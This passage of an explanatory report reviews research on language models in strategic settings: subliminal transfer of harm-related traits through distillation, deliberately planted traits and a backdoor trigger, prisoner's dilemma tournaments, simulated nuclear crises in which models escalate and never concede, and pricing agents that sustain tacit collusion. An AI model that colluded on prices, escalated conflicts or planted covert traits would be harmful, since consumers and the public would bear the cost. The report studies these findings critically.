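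The students were an older Qwen, Mistral's Ministral and IBM's Granite, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All three got better at the kind of question they had trained on. Tang and Yen then put each student in charge of a simulated business and measured harm avoidance, the share of scenarios in which it gave up an advantage to avoid a stated risk to people. The table shows the two students with the largest differences.

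| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| **Granite-4.1-8B** | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The Ministral student showed the same order. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with a Mistral teacher, the effect was weaker and depended on the student, and Granite showed almost no effect. The teachers had no consistent influence on whether students complied with openly harmful requests. The students apparently learned a particular way of weighing goals against harm, rather than becoming safer or less safe in general.

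To find what carried the trait, Tang and Yen looked for tokens in the answers where the opposite teacher would have chosen differently. These tokens made up about 2% of the text and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of training reduced the gap between students of the harm-avoiding teacher and students of the harm-accepting teacher from 28 points to 20 for Qwen and from 23 to about 10 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random tokens did not have this effect.

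Paraphrasing did not remove the trait either. Tang and Yen had each untrained student model rewrite the teachers' answers, then trained all three students on each rewritten set. In all nine combinations, the harm-avoiding teacher's student still avoided harm more often, though the gap was about 4 points in one combination and more than 26 in another. The choice of rewriter could also affect a student's behavior. When Ministral rewrote the original teacher's answers, the Qwen student became 14.5 points less harm-avoiding than before any training.

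Later safety training helped more. The most effective kind trained student models to prefer the safer response in each pair. The table gives harm avoidance before and after this training.

| Student | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 45.6% → 52.1% | 31.0% → 39.3% | 14.6 → 12.8 points |
| **Granite-4.1-8B** | 44.7% → 72.5% | 28.1% → 65.5% | 16.6 → 7.0 points |

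The difference between teachers persisted, but for Granite its effect was much smaller than that of the safety training. Another method, training students to imitate safe answers, instead cut harm avoidance to below 8% in every student. Their accuracy on science questions also fell by 13 to 27 points, so something probably went wrong with that training, and the result is weak evidence about safety training in general.

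Tang and Yen's statistical tests compare students' answers scenario by scenario, so they show that two particular students differ, but not how much the result would change if the researchers retrained the same student. Retraining is the most important missing check, because Dang and colleagues' results varied so much between seeds. Still, the order was consistent across three students and nine rewriting combinations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

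### What this does to the games

In the distillation game, an output's value is how much it improves the student at some task. By that measure, Tang and Yen's two sets of answers have almost the same value, because the Qwen students trained on them scored 56% and 58% on new science questions. But the students differed by 28 points in harm avoidance. A developer that judged the data by the science scores would have no reason to prefer either set.

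The omission can change who gains from copying. In the earlier game between a leader and a follower, the follower gets 5 by copying the leader's full outputs and 3 by training alone. Suppose the outputs also carry a trait that will lower the follower's payoff by 3, through lost customers or extra training. If the follower doesn't know this, it copies expecting 5 but gets 2, less than it would get by training alone. If it does know, it trains alone even when full outputs are available, so the leader can safely publish them. The leader then gets 6 and the follower 3, instead of the 4 and 2 they get when the leader has to publish summaries. A well-known risk of inheriting bad traits could therefore deter copying as a penalty would.

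The transferred trait may also be welcome. Teacher models that avoided harm made their students more careful, so a company that distils a rival's model might get some of the rival's safety training for free. Neither company chose this outcome or set a price on it. Game theory can model an uncertain payoff if the players assign probabilities to it, but a developer can't do that for a trait it hasn't thought of.

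Defences designed to protect skills may not stop traits from passing to a student model. Antidistillation alters a model's outputs and can make them less useful for learning mathematics, but nobody has tested whether it also blocks traits. Tang and Yen's rewriting results suggest that changing the wording would not reliably stop a disposition from passing to the student.

### Planting a trait on purpose

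Researchers deliberately gave the teacher models in these experiments their traits, and a provider could in principle do the same to discourage copying. Watermarks already pass on a harmless preference for certain words. A harmful trait would be much worse for the provider, because its paying customers use the same model and would be exposed to the trait first, unless the provider could tell copiers from customers. Anthropic's apology for secretly degrading suspected copiers' answers shows how badly customers may react even when a provider targets only suspected copiers.

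The results would also be hard to control. Transfer varied widely between random seeds and between pairs of models. When Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive only after a certain phrase, its students inherited none of that behaviour, although the teacher's training may have been too weak for a fair test. A trait kept secret can't deter rivals, and a rival that knows about it can test its student or choose another teacher.

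### From the laboratory to frontier training

In nearly all of these experiments, the student's final round of training used only one teacher's outputs, and that teacher had an unusually strong trait. A frontier developer mixes a rival's outputs with human text, its own models' outputs and answers from other companies' models, whose traits may differ or cancel out. Tang and Yen found that replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's raised harm avoidance, so dilution weakens the transfer. It is still unknown how little of a rival's data is too little to have an effect. Feng and colleagues showed that transfer grows with the number of different examples, but they did not test whether a fixed number of examples loses its effect in a much larger mixture.

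A rival's outputs may be a tiny fraction of pre-training data but a large part of a later stage, such as fine-tuning on worked solutions. Laboratory results are more relevant to that later stage. But frontier developers usually follow it with a lot of reinforcement learning and safety training, which Granite's results suggest could shrink an inherited difference considerably.

Model size is another gap in the evidence. Cloud and colleagues' students included GPT-4.1, a commercial model of undisclosed size. The largest students of known size had 32 billion parameters and were used in the deletion experiment, where teacher and student were the same model. The traits were also simple. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge this about their own study, according to Nature Asia, and say it is still unclear how more complex traits could pass between models. A direct test would train several copies of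 a large model on realistic data mixtures that differ only in how much of a rival's output they contain. Few organisations outside the frontier companies could afford this.

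## Experiments with language models playing games against each other

To study the habits of play that models acquire in training, researchers explain a game to finished models, let them play and record every move. According to the survey by Sun and colleagues, early models such as GPT-4 regularly missed the best option even in games with two players and two choices. Newer models usually find it. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), models chose an equilibrium move 91% of the time on average when they saw a game without any story around it. In games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where several policies are reasonable, models from different developers choose different ones.

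### Tournaments with an uncertain end

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3, 0, 5 and 1). Six of them began with 24 agents, with two copies each of ten simple programs, an OpenAI model and a Google model. The programs included tit for tat, grim trigger and one that moved at random. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, all the agents played each other, and the researchers then multiplied each type's number of copies by the square of the ratio of its score to the average type's score. A type that scored 20% above average therefore grew by about 44%, before rounding.

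After each round, the match ended with a fixed probability, which the models knew. A 10% chance of ending corresponds to *δ* = 0.9, a 25% chance to 0.75 and a 75% chance to 0.25. With these payoffs, steady cooperation can be an equilibrium only if *δ* is at least 1/2, so it can be one in the first two cases but not in the third. The table shows how often the two more advanced models cooperated and how many copies each had at the end.

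| Chance of ending | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Final copies of Gemini | Final copies of GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| **25%** | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| **75%** | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

Gemini followed the theory closely. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when further rounds were least likely, and it was eliminated by the third phase. But a match with a 75% chance of ending after each round lasts only 1.3 rounds on average, so the last row mostly describes opening moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

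The seventh tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and removed most of the simple programs. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round. The table shows how often each model cooperated after each possible result of the previous round.

| Previous round | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 99.6% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| **Only the opponent defected** | 47.3% | 62.6% | 9.1% |
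| **Only the model defected** | 32.3% | 64.7% | 15.9% |
| **Both defected** | 16.3% | 39.7% | 15.1% |

The models behaved almost identically as long as nobody defected. Claude was the most willing to cooperate again after a defection, and Gemini was the least. Each model started with four copies, and Gemini finished with six, Claude with five and GPT with three, so forgiveness alone doesn't explain which models did well.

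Payne and Alloui-Cros call these patterns "strategic fingerprints", but the patterns can change with the opponents. GPT-4o mini cooperated after a lone defection by its opponent 47.3% of the time here, but only 15.5% of the time in the earlier 10% tournament, where most opponents were simple programs. The figures describe one model per developer in one population.

The models also explained each move, and Gemini's explanations mentioned more often than GPT's how long the match might last. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning drove the decisions. That is plausible, but an explanation can accompany a move without causing it. Their sample from the 75% tournament also included only ten of GPT's explanations.

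No model learned anything between matches, although the tournaments are described in evolutionary terms. Selection changed the number of copies, and each copy remembered only its current match. The tournaments therefore provide little evidence about steering an opponent whose weights change, which is what the shapers did in earlier experiments.

### Newer models, different habits

The models in those tournaments are now old, and their successors play very differently. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. The models were fairly similar in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. The table shows three models in games known to end after ten rounds.

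| | Cooperation overall | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds, then defected in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. This is a good policy against an opponent that cooperates until someone defects, although backward induction prescribes defecting from the start. Claude seemed to play the last round much like the others. Its overall pattern of responses to cooperation and defection would give a 57% cooperation rate in round ten if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may simply not apply backward induction.

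Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, so the old description of OpenAI's models as trusting and Google's as ruthless no longer fits. A company that has learned how a rival's agent plays may have to relearn this after the next release. By these figures, defection rises from about 50% to 94% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, which is less than double, so Affonso exaggerates in writing that a customer who upgraded would face 33 times as many defections.

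Comparisons between cheap and expensive models are less reliable, because the two groups faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played both each other and fixed programs. The nine frontier models played only fixed programs, so Claude Opus 4.6 never played Gemini 3 Pro, and each of their combinations had only one trial. A model that copies its opponent will cooperate more among cooperative opponents, which could explain part of the 30-point gap between Anthropic's cheap and expensive models. The difference in opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's behavior, because it defected whatever its opponent did.

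In another design, models write complete strategies instead of choosing each move. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models each write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Systems from each model's developer then turned its strategies into code. A simulated population began with four agents of each attitude. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to multiply, until one attitude had taken over. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude would win a third of the 500 runs.

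With the standard prompt, aggression won 2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the developer matters more than the model's generation. These figures only weakly support this, because the two Google models differ from each other, while Gemini 2.5 Flash matches the models from the other two companies.

A second study, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), applied the method to four Chinese models. Aggressive strategies won between 1% of runs (Qwen3-Max) and 9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro). The average was 5%, the same as for the four American models, although the two studies used different software to turn strategies into code. This is some evidence against a general Chinese or American style of play. But each model's strategies competed only against others from the same model, so neither study shows what happens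 when Chinese and American models play each other.

### Recognising a famous game

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may repeat the standard advice instead of working out a response. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that an uncertain ending and unfamiliar opponents make memorised answers much less useful. Those conditions rule out repeating a fixed sequence of moves, but a model could still have learned from its training data to cooperate when a game is likely to continue and defect when it isn't. Gemini's behaviour is as consistent with that rule as with fresh reasoning.

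Disguising the game is a better check. One of Zúñiga Bolívar's prompts described it as a practical situation, such as a trade negotiation, and the resulting strategy was then translated back. The share of runs that aggressive strategies won rose for all four models, from 2% to 5% for Claude, from 14% to 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2% to 12% for GPT and from 2% to 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Perhaps the models wrote more cooperative strategies when they recognised the famous game. But the new story could also have changed what they treated as appropriate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

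### The same game in different words

Rewording a character description can change how often a model cooperates more than switching to another developer's model. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma as the same character, and varied the format of the character's description. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain description and 23.0% with a more descriptive one. This 75-point difference is larger than the range across Affonso's 25 models. Format changed cooperation by up to 78 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek V3.2.

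Playing against another model can magnify such differences. When GPT-5.2 faced four fixed programs, the same change of format shifted its cooperation by only 27 points on average. When a model plays a copy of itself, a slightly greater tendency to defect can provoke retaliation, which provokes more. The differences weren't magnified for every model, and the change of format affected DeepSeek less against a copy than against the programs.

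Other changes mattered less in this study. Describing the game in terms of morality or risk shifted cooperation by at most 19 points, and changing how the prompt presented past moves shifted it by at most 14. Older models could be far more sensitive to the story. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) reanalysed results that Lorè and Heydari had published for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In a single prisoner's dilemma with identical payoffs, GPT-4 never cooperated when the story was a business meeting, but cooperated 98.7% of the time when it was a conversation between friends. *Same Game, Different Story* takes these rates from published charts, but no plausible reading error could account for a gap that large.

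Some results stay the same when the story around a game changes. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined how models infer an opponent's strategy in repeated games, and its main findings held when the prompt cast the model as a chief executive making financial decisions. A model may understand the situation equally well in both versions and still act differently in each.

When *GT-HarmBench* added explicit numerical payoffs to realistic scenarios, 14 models chose equilibrium moves 7.7 points more often in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, and they chose the option with the best total result 10.6 points less often. Laboratory games with visible payoffs may therefore make models look more selfish than they would be in an ordinary negotiation, which has no written payoffs.

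Even the order of the options affected coordination in that benchmark. Affonso randomised both the order of the options and their letter labels. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always calls them A and B, in that order, and acknowledges that whether swapping them would change the results is unknown.

### Who the opponent is

A good player should sometimes respond to a change in the opponent's identity, unlike a change in wording. In the beauty contest game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others average 37, as first-time players typically do, the target in a large group is about 25. A player who expects the others to choose 25 should choose a lower number. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

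*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) told models that they were playing against either humans or other AI models, and treated differences in their guesses between the two cases as a measure of self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that a model may have read that people guess around 37 and that computers reason further. That would give it a good reason to guess lower against computers, even if it knew nothing about itself.

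People make a similar adjustment. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which more people chose 0 when playing this game against language models than against other people. Most of those who chose 0 against the models said they expected the models to reason all the way to 0, and some expected the models to be more cooperative. People with strong strategic reasoning were especially likely to choose 0.

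Whether choosing 0 wins depends on what the models guess. If nine opponents all guess 37 and a player chooses 0, the average is 33.3 and the target is two-thirds of that, or 22.2. The player loses because 37 is closer to the target than 0. People who expect perfect reasoning could therefore lose money against a model that plays like a person.

Experiments in which people and models adjust to each other over many rounds would be more informative, but few exist. *BehaviorBench* (2026) notes that most earlier studies had models play only against other models. Its own test places models in beauty contests that people had already played on MobLab, a platform for economics experiments. This shows how well a model anticipates people, but the recorded players can't respond to the model.

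### A new model that neither side uses

When companies use models to bargain for them, releasing a new model can change who gains even if nobody chooses it. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, studied this with data from GLEE, a benchmark of economic games played in ordinary language. The data cover 587,000 decisions by 13 models in 1,320 configurations. In some games the models divided a sum of money, in others they agreed on a price, and in the rest a seller tried to persuade a buyer that a product was good.

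Shapira and colleagues used these results to estimate what each pair of models earns under different rules, such as whether the players can send messages. They then built a larger game on these estimates, in which two parties, Alice and Bob, each choose a model to act for them, and their choices form a Nash equilibrium. A regulator, who can predict this equilibrium under every set of rules, picks the rules that make the outcome fairest or most efficient.

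When the players divide money, fairness is 1 − 4(*p* − 1/2)², where *p* is Alice's share. An equal split scores 1 and a 55–45 split scores 0.99. In one example, four models are available at first, and then a fifth appears.

| | Fairness | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four models, original rules** | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| **Five models, original rules** | 0.976 | – | – |
| **Five models, new rules** | 0.990 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

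Under the original rules, Alice would adopt the fifth model, making the outcome less fair. The regulator therefore switches to the new rules, under which neither party uses that model. Bob still loses 0.04, and Alice gains 0.03. Shapira and colleagues call this the "Poisoned Apple" effect. The new model only has to be attractive to one side under the existing rules, even if it isn't better in general.

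Repeating the calculation for every way of adding one model to a smaller set gave more than 50,000 comparisons for each kind of game and each regulatory goal. Many releases helped one side and hurt the other. In up to about three in ten of those cases, the rules changed and neither side used the new model. Letting the regulator ban one model made such cases more common. In bargaining games with a fairness goal, their share rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. The regulator had more combinations of rules and bans to choose from, so a release could change the best combination in more ways.

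The 50,000 comparisons all reuse the same 13 models' results, so they are much less independent than their number suggests. The payoff estimates are also rough, because about 13,000 persuasion games spread over 169 pairings and eight sets of rules leave only about ten games for each estimate. When two sets of rules score almost the same, chance could determine which one looks better and create a switch that more data would remove. The study shows that the effect can arise from the recorded behaviour of real models, but how often it does is uncertain. The models are also old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no actual regulator knows the equilibrium under every possible rule.

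### Simulated nuclear crises

Rival countries may one day ask language models for advice during a confrontation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that model that this was an accident.

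At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident turned a lesser attack or threat by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something, even when losing. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

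Deadlines seemed to change how the models behaved. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models, but it won six of eight games with one, often by escalating suddenly near the end. Claude won all six of its games against the other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one. In one game, just before GPT-5.2 attacked, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back because it had done so before. The sample is small, and the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines.

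Some of the models' apparent personalities came from the script. Payne describes Gemini as a "madman" who used unpredictability as a tool, but the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Claude also talked about its reputation for unpredictability when it played that leader. Some storylines included a warning to the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again, which encourages a player to act at once.

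The absence of concessions is also hard to interpret. A real leader might give up territory to save millions of lives, but this game had a winner and a loser, and the models had no population to protect and only points to lose. Because the stakes existed only in the prompt, the results can't show whether a model would act the same way if it believed its advice would have real consequences.

No people played under the same rules, so it is also impossible to tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, which found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But that study used older models and a different exercise.

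The simulation is also limited as evidence about rival countries because all three models are American. Affonso's tournament pitted Chinese models against American ones, but in ordinary laboratory games where the models didn't represent countries. A government's decision would also pass through advisers, officers and allies, any of whom could question a model's recommendation or ask for more time. Payne's 95% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a real crisis would turn nuclear. The more useful result for a defence ministry is that GPT-5.2 looked cautious in scenarios without a deadline but launched nuclear strikes in scenarios with one, so testing a model only without a deadline could miss its most dangerous behaviour.

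## Pricing algorithms: laboratory and market evidence

Researchers can study how rival companies' pricing software adapts to each other in both simulations and real markets. The main concern is tacit collusion, in which prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. In the studies below, the competitive level is the Nash equilibrium price of a single round, and the monopoly level is the price one owner of all the firms would charge.

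### Why undercutting may not pay

Several laboratory studies use the same simulated market. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make, and customers can buy either product or neither. At the competitive price of 1.47, each firm earns about 22 per round for every 100 potential customers. At the monopoly price of 1.92, each earns about 34. Either firm could then cut its price to 1.66 and earn 41 for one round, while its rival's profit fell to 20. But if the rival charged 1.47 in every later round, the first firm could earn at most 22 a round. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, high prices can be an equilibrium if the firms care enough about later rounds, which here requires a *δ* of about 0.4 or more.

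An algorithm can discover this by trial and error, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, were the first to demonstrate in full. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(*s*, *p*) estimates the present and future profit from charging price *p* when the two firms' last prices were *s*. With 15 possible prices per firm, the table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

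Q(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − *a*)Q(*s*, *p*) + *a*[profit + *δ* × highest entry for *s*′],

where *s*′ is the new pair of prices and *a* is the size of the update. If price cuts tend to lead to rounds of low prices, the estimates for price cuts fall, even when the cuts are profitable at first.

The algorithms began with random prices and experimented less over time. They had no prior information about the market and could not communicate. In the main setting, their profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. The figure was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

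To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to undercut the other for one round. The other algorithm responded by cutting its price, and both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. When both had been charging 1.78, for instance, the undercut algorithm dropped its price to about 1.54. This punishment made undercutting unprofitable in over 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further in the next round, which would be surprising if they were simply drifting back to their old prices.

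With typical settings, the algorithms took 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which is almost a century if prices change every hour, or 19 months if they change every minute. But prices began to rise much earlier.

### Strategy or poor learning

High prices can also result from poor learning. Suppose an algorithm that ignores its rival's prices tries 1.66 once, when the rival is charging 1.40, and earns only 16. If it later stops experimenting when both firms charge 1.92, it will never discover that 1.66 would now earn 41. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, credits den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel's *Artificial Collusion*, among others, with showing that too little exploration can produce prices that look collusive. The difference between poor learning and collusion matters in practice because a smarter rival could exploit a poor learner, whose owner would probably replace it.

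Calvano and colleagues tested this explanation by making collusion impossible to sustain. When they removed the algorithms' memory of past prices, so that neither could punish the other, most of the extra profit disappeared. When they lowered *δ* to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and the coarse grid of allowed prices could account for up to 12 points of that 16%. They also checked whether the algorithms were missing easy profits, and found that in about half of the sessions in the main setting, each algorithm was playing a best response to the other. The average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. Poor learning can't easily explain all of these results, though it may explain some details, such as a slight rise in profits at still lower values of *δ*, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to the learning process.

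Lee reports that Asker and colleagues found that prices depend on whether an algorithm learns only from what its own price earned or also from what other prices would have earned. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the disputed algorithms explored mechanically, and that algorithms that explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a more competitive market, where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Of the 21 pairings that did not involve an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices within ten million rounds. Two UCB algorithms kept prices near the maximum, but each could have earned much more by undercutting the other, so this looks like a failure to learn. Q-learning can discover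 collusion, but many other algorithms do not.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known market evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Pricing software became widely available to these stations in 2017. The researchers had detailed price records but no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four markers of software pricing shifted within four weeks, according to a summary by Clark and Ershov (2023) with the same title. About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

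An owner might buy software when local conditions are already changing, so simply comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters as an instrument, a factor that influences whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margins. A decision made for a whole brand is less likely to reflect conditions in one town.

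In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated that adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 9% at gas stations with local competitors but did not raise them at stations without any. In areas with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and did not change if only one did. The published version reports the same pattern and adds that in areas with three stations, margins rose only if all three adopted.

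The comparison with monopoly stations is the most informative part of the study, because better demand prediction alone should have raised margins there too. The results instead suggest that the software weakened competition between adopters. But this conclusion depends on the instrument, and would be wrong if headquarters changed something else about their stations at the same time.

The study also can't show how the software raised margins. The algorithms may have learned to punish price cuts, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. They may instead have followed a fixed rule that matched any cut within minutes, leaving a rival little to gain from undercutting. Clark and Ershov discuss a third possibility, that competing stations bought software from the same supplier, which could have coordinated their prices. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to inspect the software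 or force some stations to cut prices, as in the laboratory.

### Language models that never heard of collusion from their users

A language model used for pricing normally follows a fixed policy that responds to the past prices in its prompt, and *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) models it this way.

Fish and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents into Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds and its own notes. They instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. One prompt also warned against actions that undermine profitability, while the other noted that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were much higher with the first prompt, sometimes exceeding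 the monopoly price.

The table gives averages for the last 50 rounds in some of the experiments. The patience variant of the undercutting prompt told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. Fish and colleagues ran the GPT-5.2 test in February 2026.

| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Competitive level** | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| **GPT-4, undercutting prompt** | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| **GPT-4, patience variant** | 1.69 | 28.3 |
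| **GPT-5.2, profit prompt** | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| **Monopoly level** | 1.92 | 33.8 |

As a monopolist with the same notes and history, GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all 12 runs of one test, so it was not simply bad at setting prices. Fish and colleagues also tested whether agents kept prices high to avoid price wars. They reset finished games to an earlier round, erased an agent's notes and inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average. Inserting sentences about undercutting instead lowered it by 0.038. Erasing the notes can't explain these opposite effects, so the agents did act on the inserted text. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their original plans mentioned price wars, so avoiding them may explain only part of the result.

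The evidence for punishment is weaker than in the Q-learning experiments. With the profit prompt, a price cut of 0.10 by one agent was followed, on average, by a cut of only about 0.01 by the other in the next round. By that estimate, an agent that permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would eventually pull its rival down to only about 1.87, and would then earn 39 a round instead of 34. Agents may respond more strongly to large cuts, but Fish and colleagues did not force any. When they paired agents with different prompts, the one with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. Some of the high prices may therefore reflect a reluctance to compete that a rival could exploit.

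*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of whether the models are being strategic, using DeepSeek-R1 agents. Two agents instructed to care only about immediate profit charged competitive prices, while two patient agents charged 22% more. The models could therefore find the competitive price, but kept prices high when future profits mattered.

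### When sellers differ

Keppo and colleagues then varied one feature at a time to see whether collusion would survive differences that are common among real companies.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two identical patient agents** | 22% |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 10% |
| **One with more market data than the other** | 7% |
| **Language model and Q-learning that keeps learning** | 8% |
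| **Language model and Q-learning that has stopped learning** | 2% |
| **Models with 32 and 14 billion parameters** | 21% |
| **Three identical patient agents** | 36% |
| **Four identical patient agents** | 11% |
| **Five identical patient agents** | 3% |

Collusion weakened when sellers differed in patience, data or type of algorithm, but not when they differed in model size. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, though the pair took longer to settle than identical models did. Three sellers had a high figure but took longer to coordinate than two, so the figure doesn't show that collusion is easiest with three.

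In a market with four sellers, Lee tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 Nano and a DeepSeek model, all with little or no reasoning. When all four sellers used the same model, they captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing with Claude, 72% with Gemini, 24% with DeepSeek and none with GPT. GPT's sellers gained nothing because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where too many customers stopped buying. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma tournament, so its behaviour there would have been a poor guide to its prices in Lee's market.

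Mixing models did not reduce collusion on average. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, and markets that included Claude were less collusive than expected. Only the market with one seller per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the largest share of the extra profit, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini raised prices most and started with the highest price, but its rivals charged a few cents less and took some of its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five.

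This gives sellers a reason to change models. A company that uses Gemini might do better by switching to DeepSeek while its rivals keep prices high. But if every seller switched, the market would fall from Gemini's 72% to DeepSeek's 24%. The choice of pricing agent could become another prisoner's dilemma, though Lee tested only cheap models and did not let sellers choose between them.

How a company uses a language model can matter as much as which model it chooses. Bichler and colleagues found that language-model agents kept prices above the competitive level when they saw the raw price history and chose one price each round. Prices fell toward the competitive level when the competing agents instead saw only a summary and, every 25 rounds, chose probabilities for a range of prices. In some mixed markets, one agent set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices stayed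 above cost without settling. Language models also earned more than slow-learning algorithms by adapting faster, but this advantage mostly disappeared against algorithms that used the rival's price to calculate what every possible price would have earned.

### Attempts to keep prices down

Collusion generally breaks competition law only if there is an agreement, so companies whose agents independently keep prices high may not be breaking the law. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1 in the market that Fish and colleagues had used. Before any remedy was applied, this model was less collusive than GPT-4. Its prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit prompt and 29% with the undercutting prompt.

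A warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not make them competitive. Deducting expected damages from profits brought prices close to the competitive level. Such damages grow with the overcharge, so a one-in-three chance of repaying three times the overcharge would cancel the gain. But to calculate the overcharge, a regulator has to know the competitive price, which is easy to find in a simulation but hard to find in a real market. The third remedy, adding a seller that priced at random, had the largest effect and pushed prices below the competitive level for that market.

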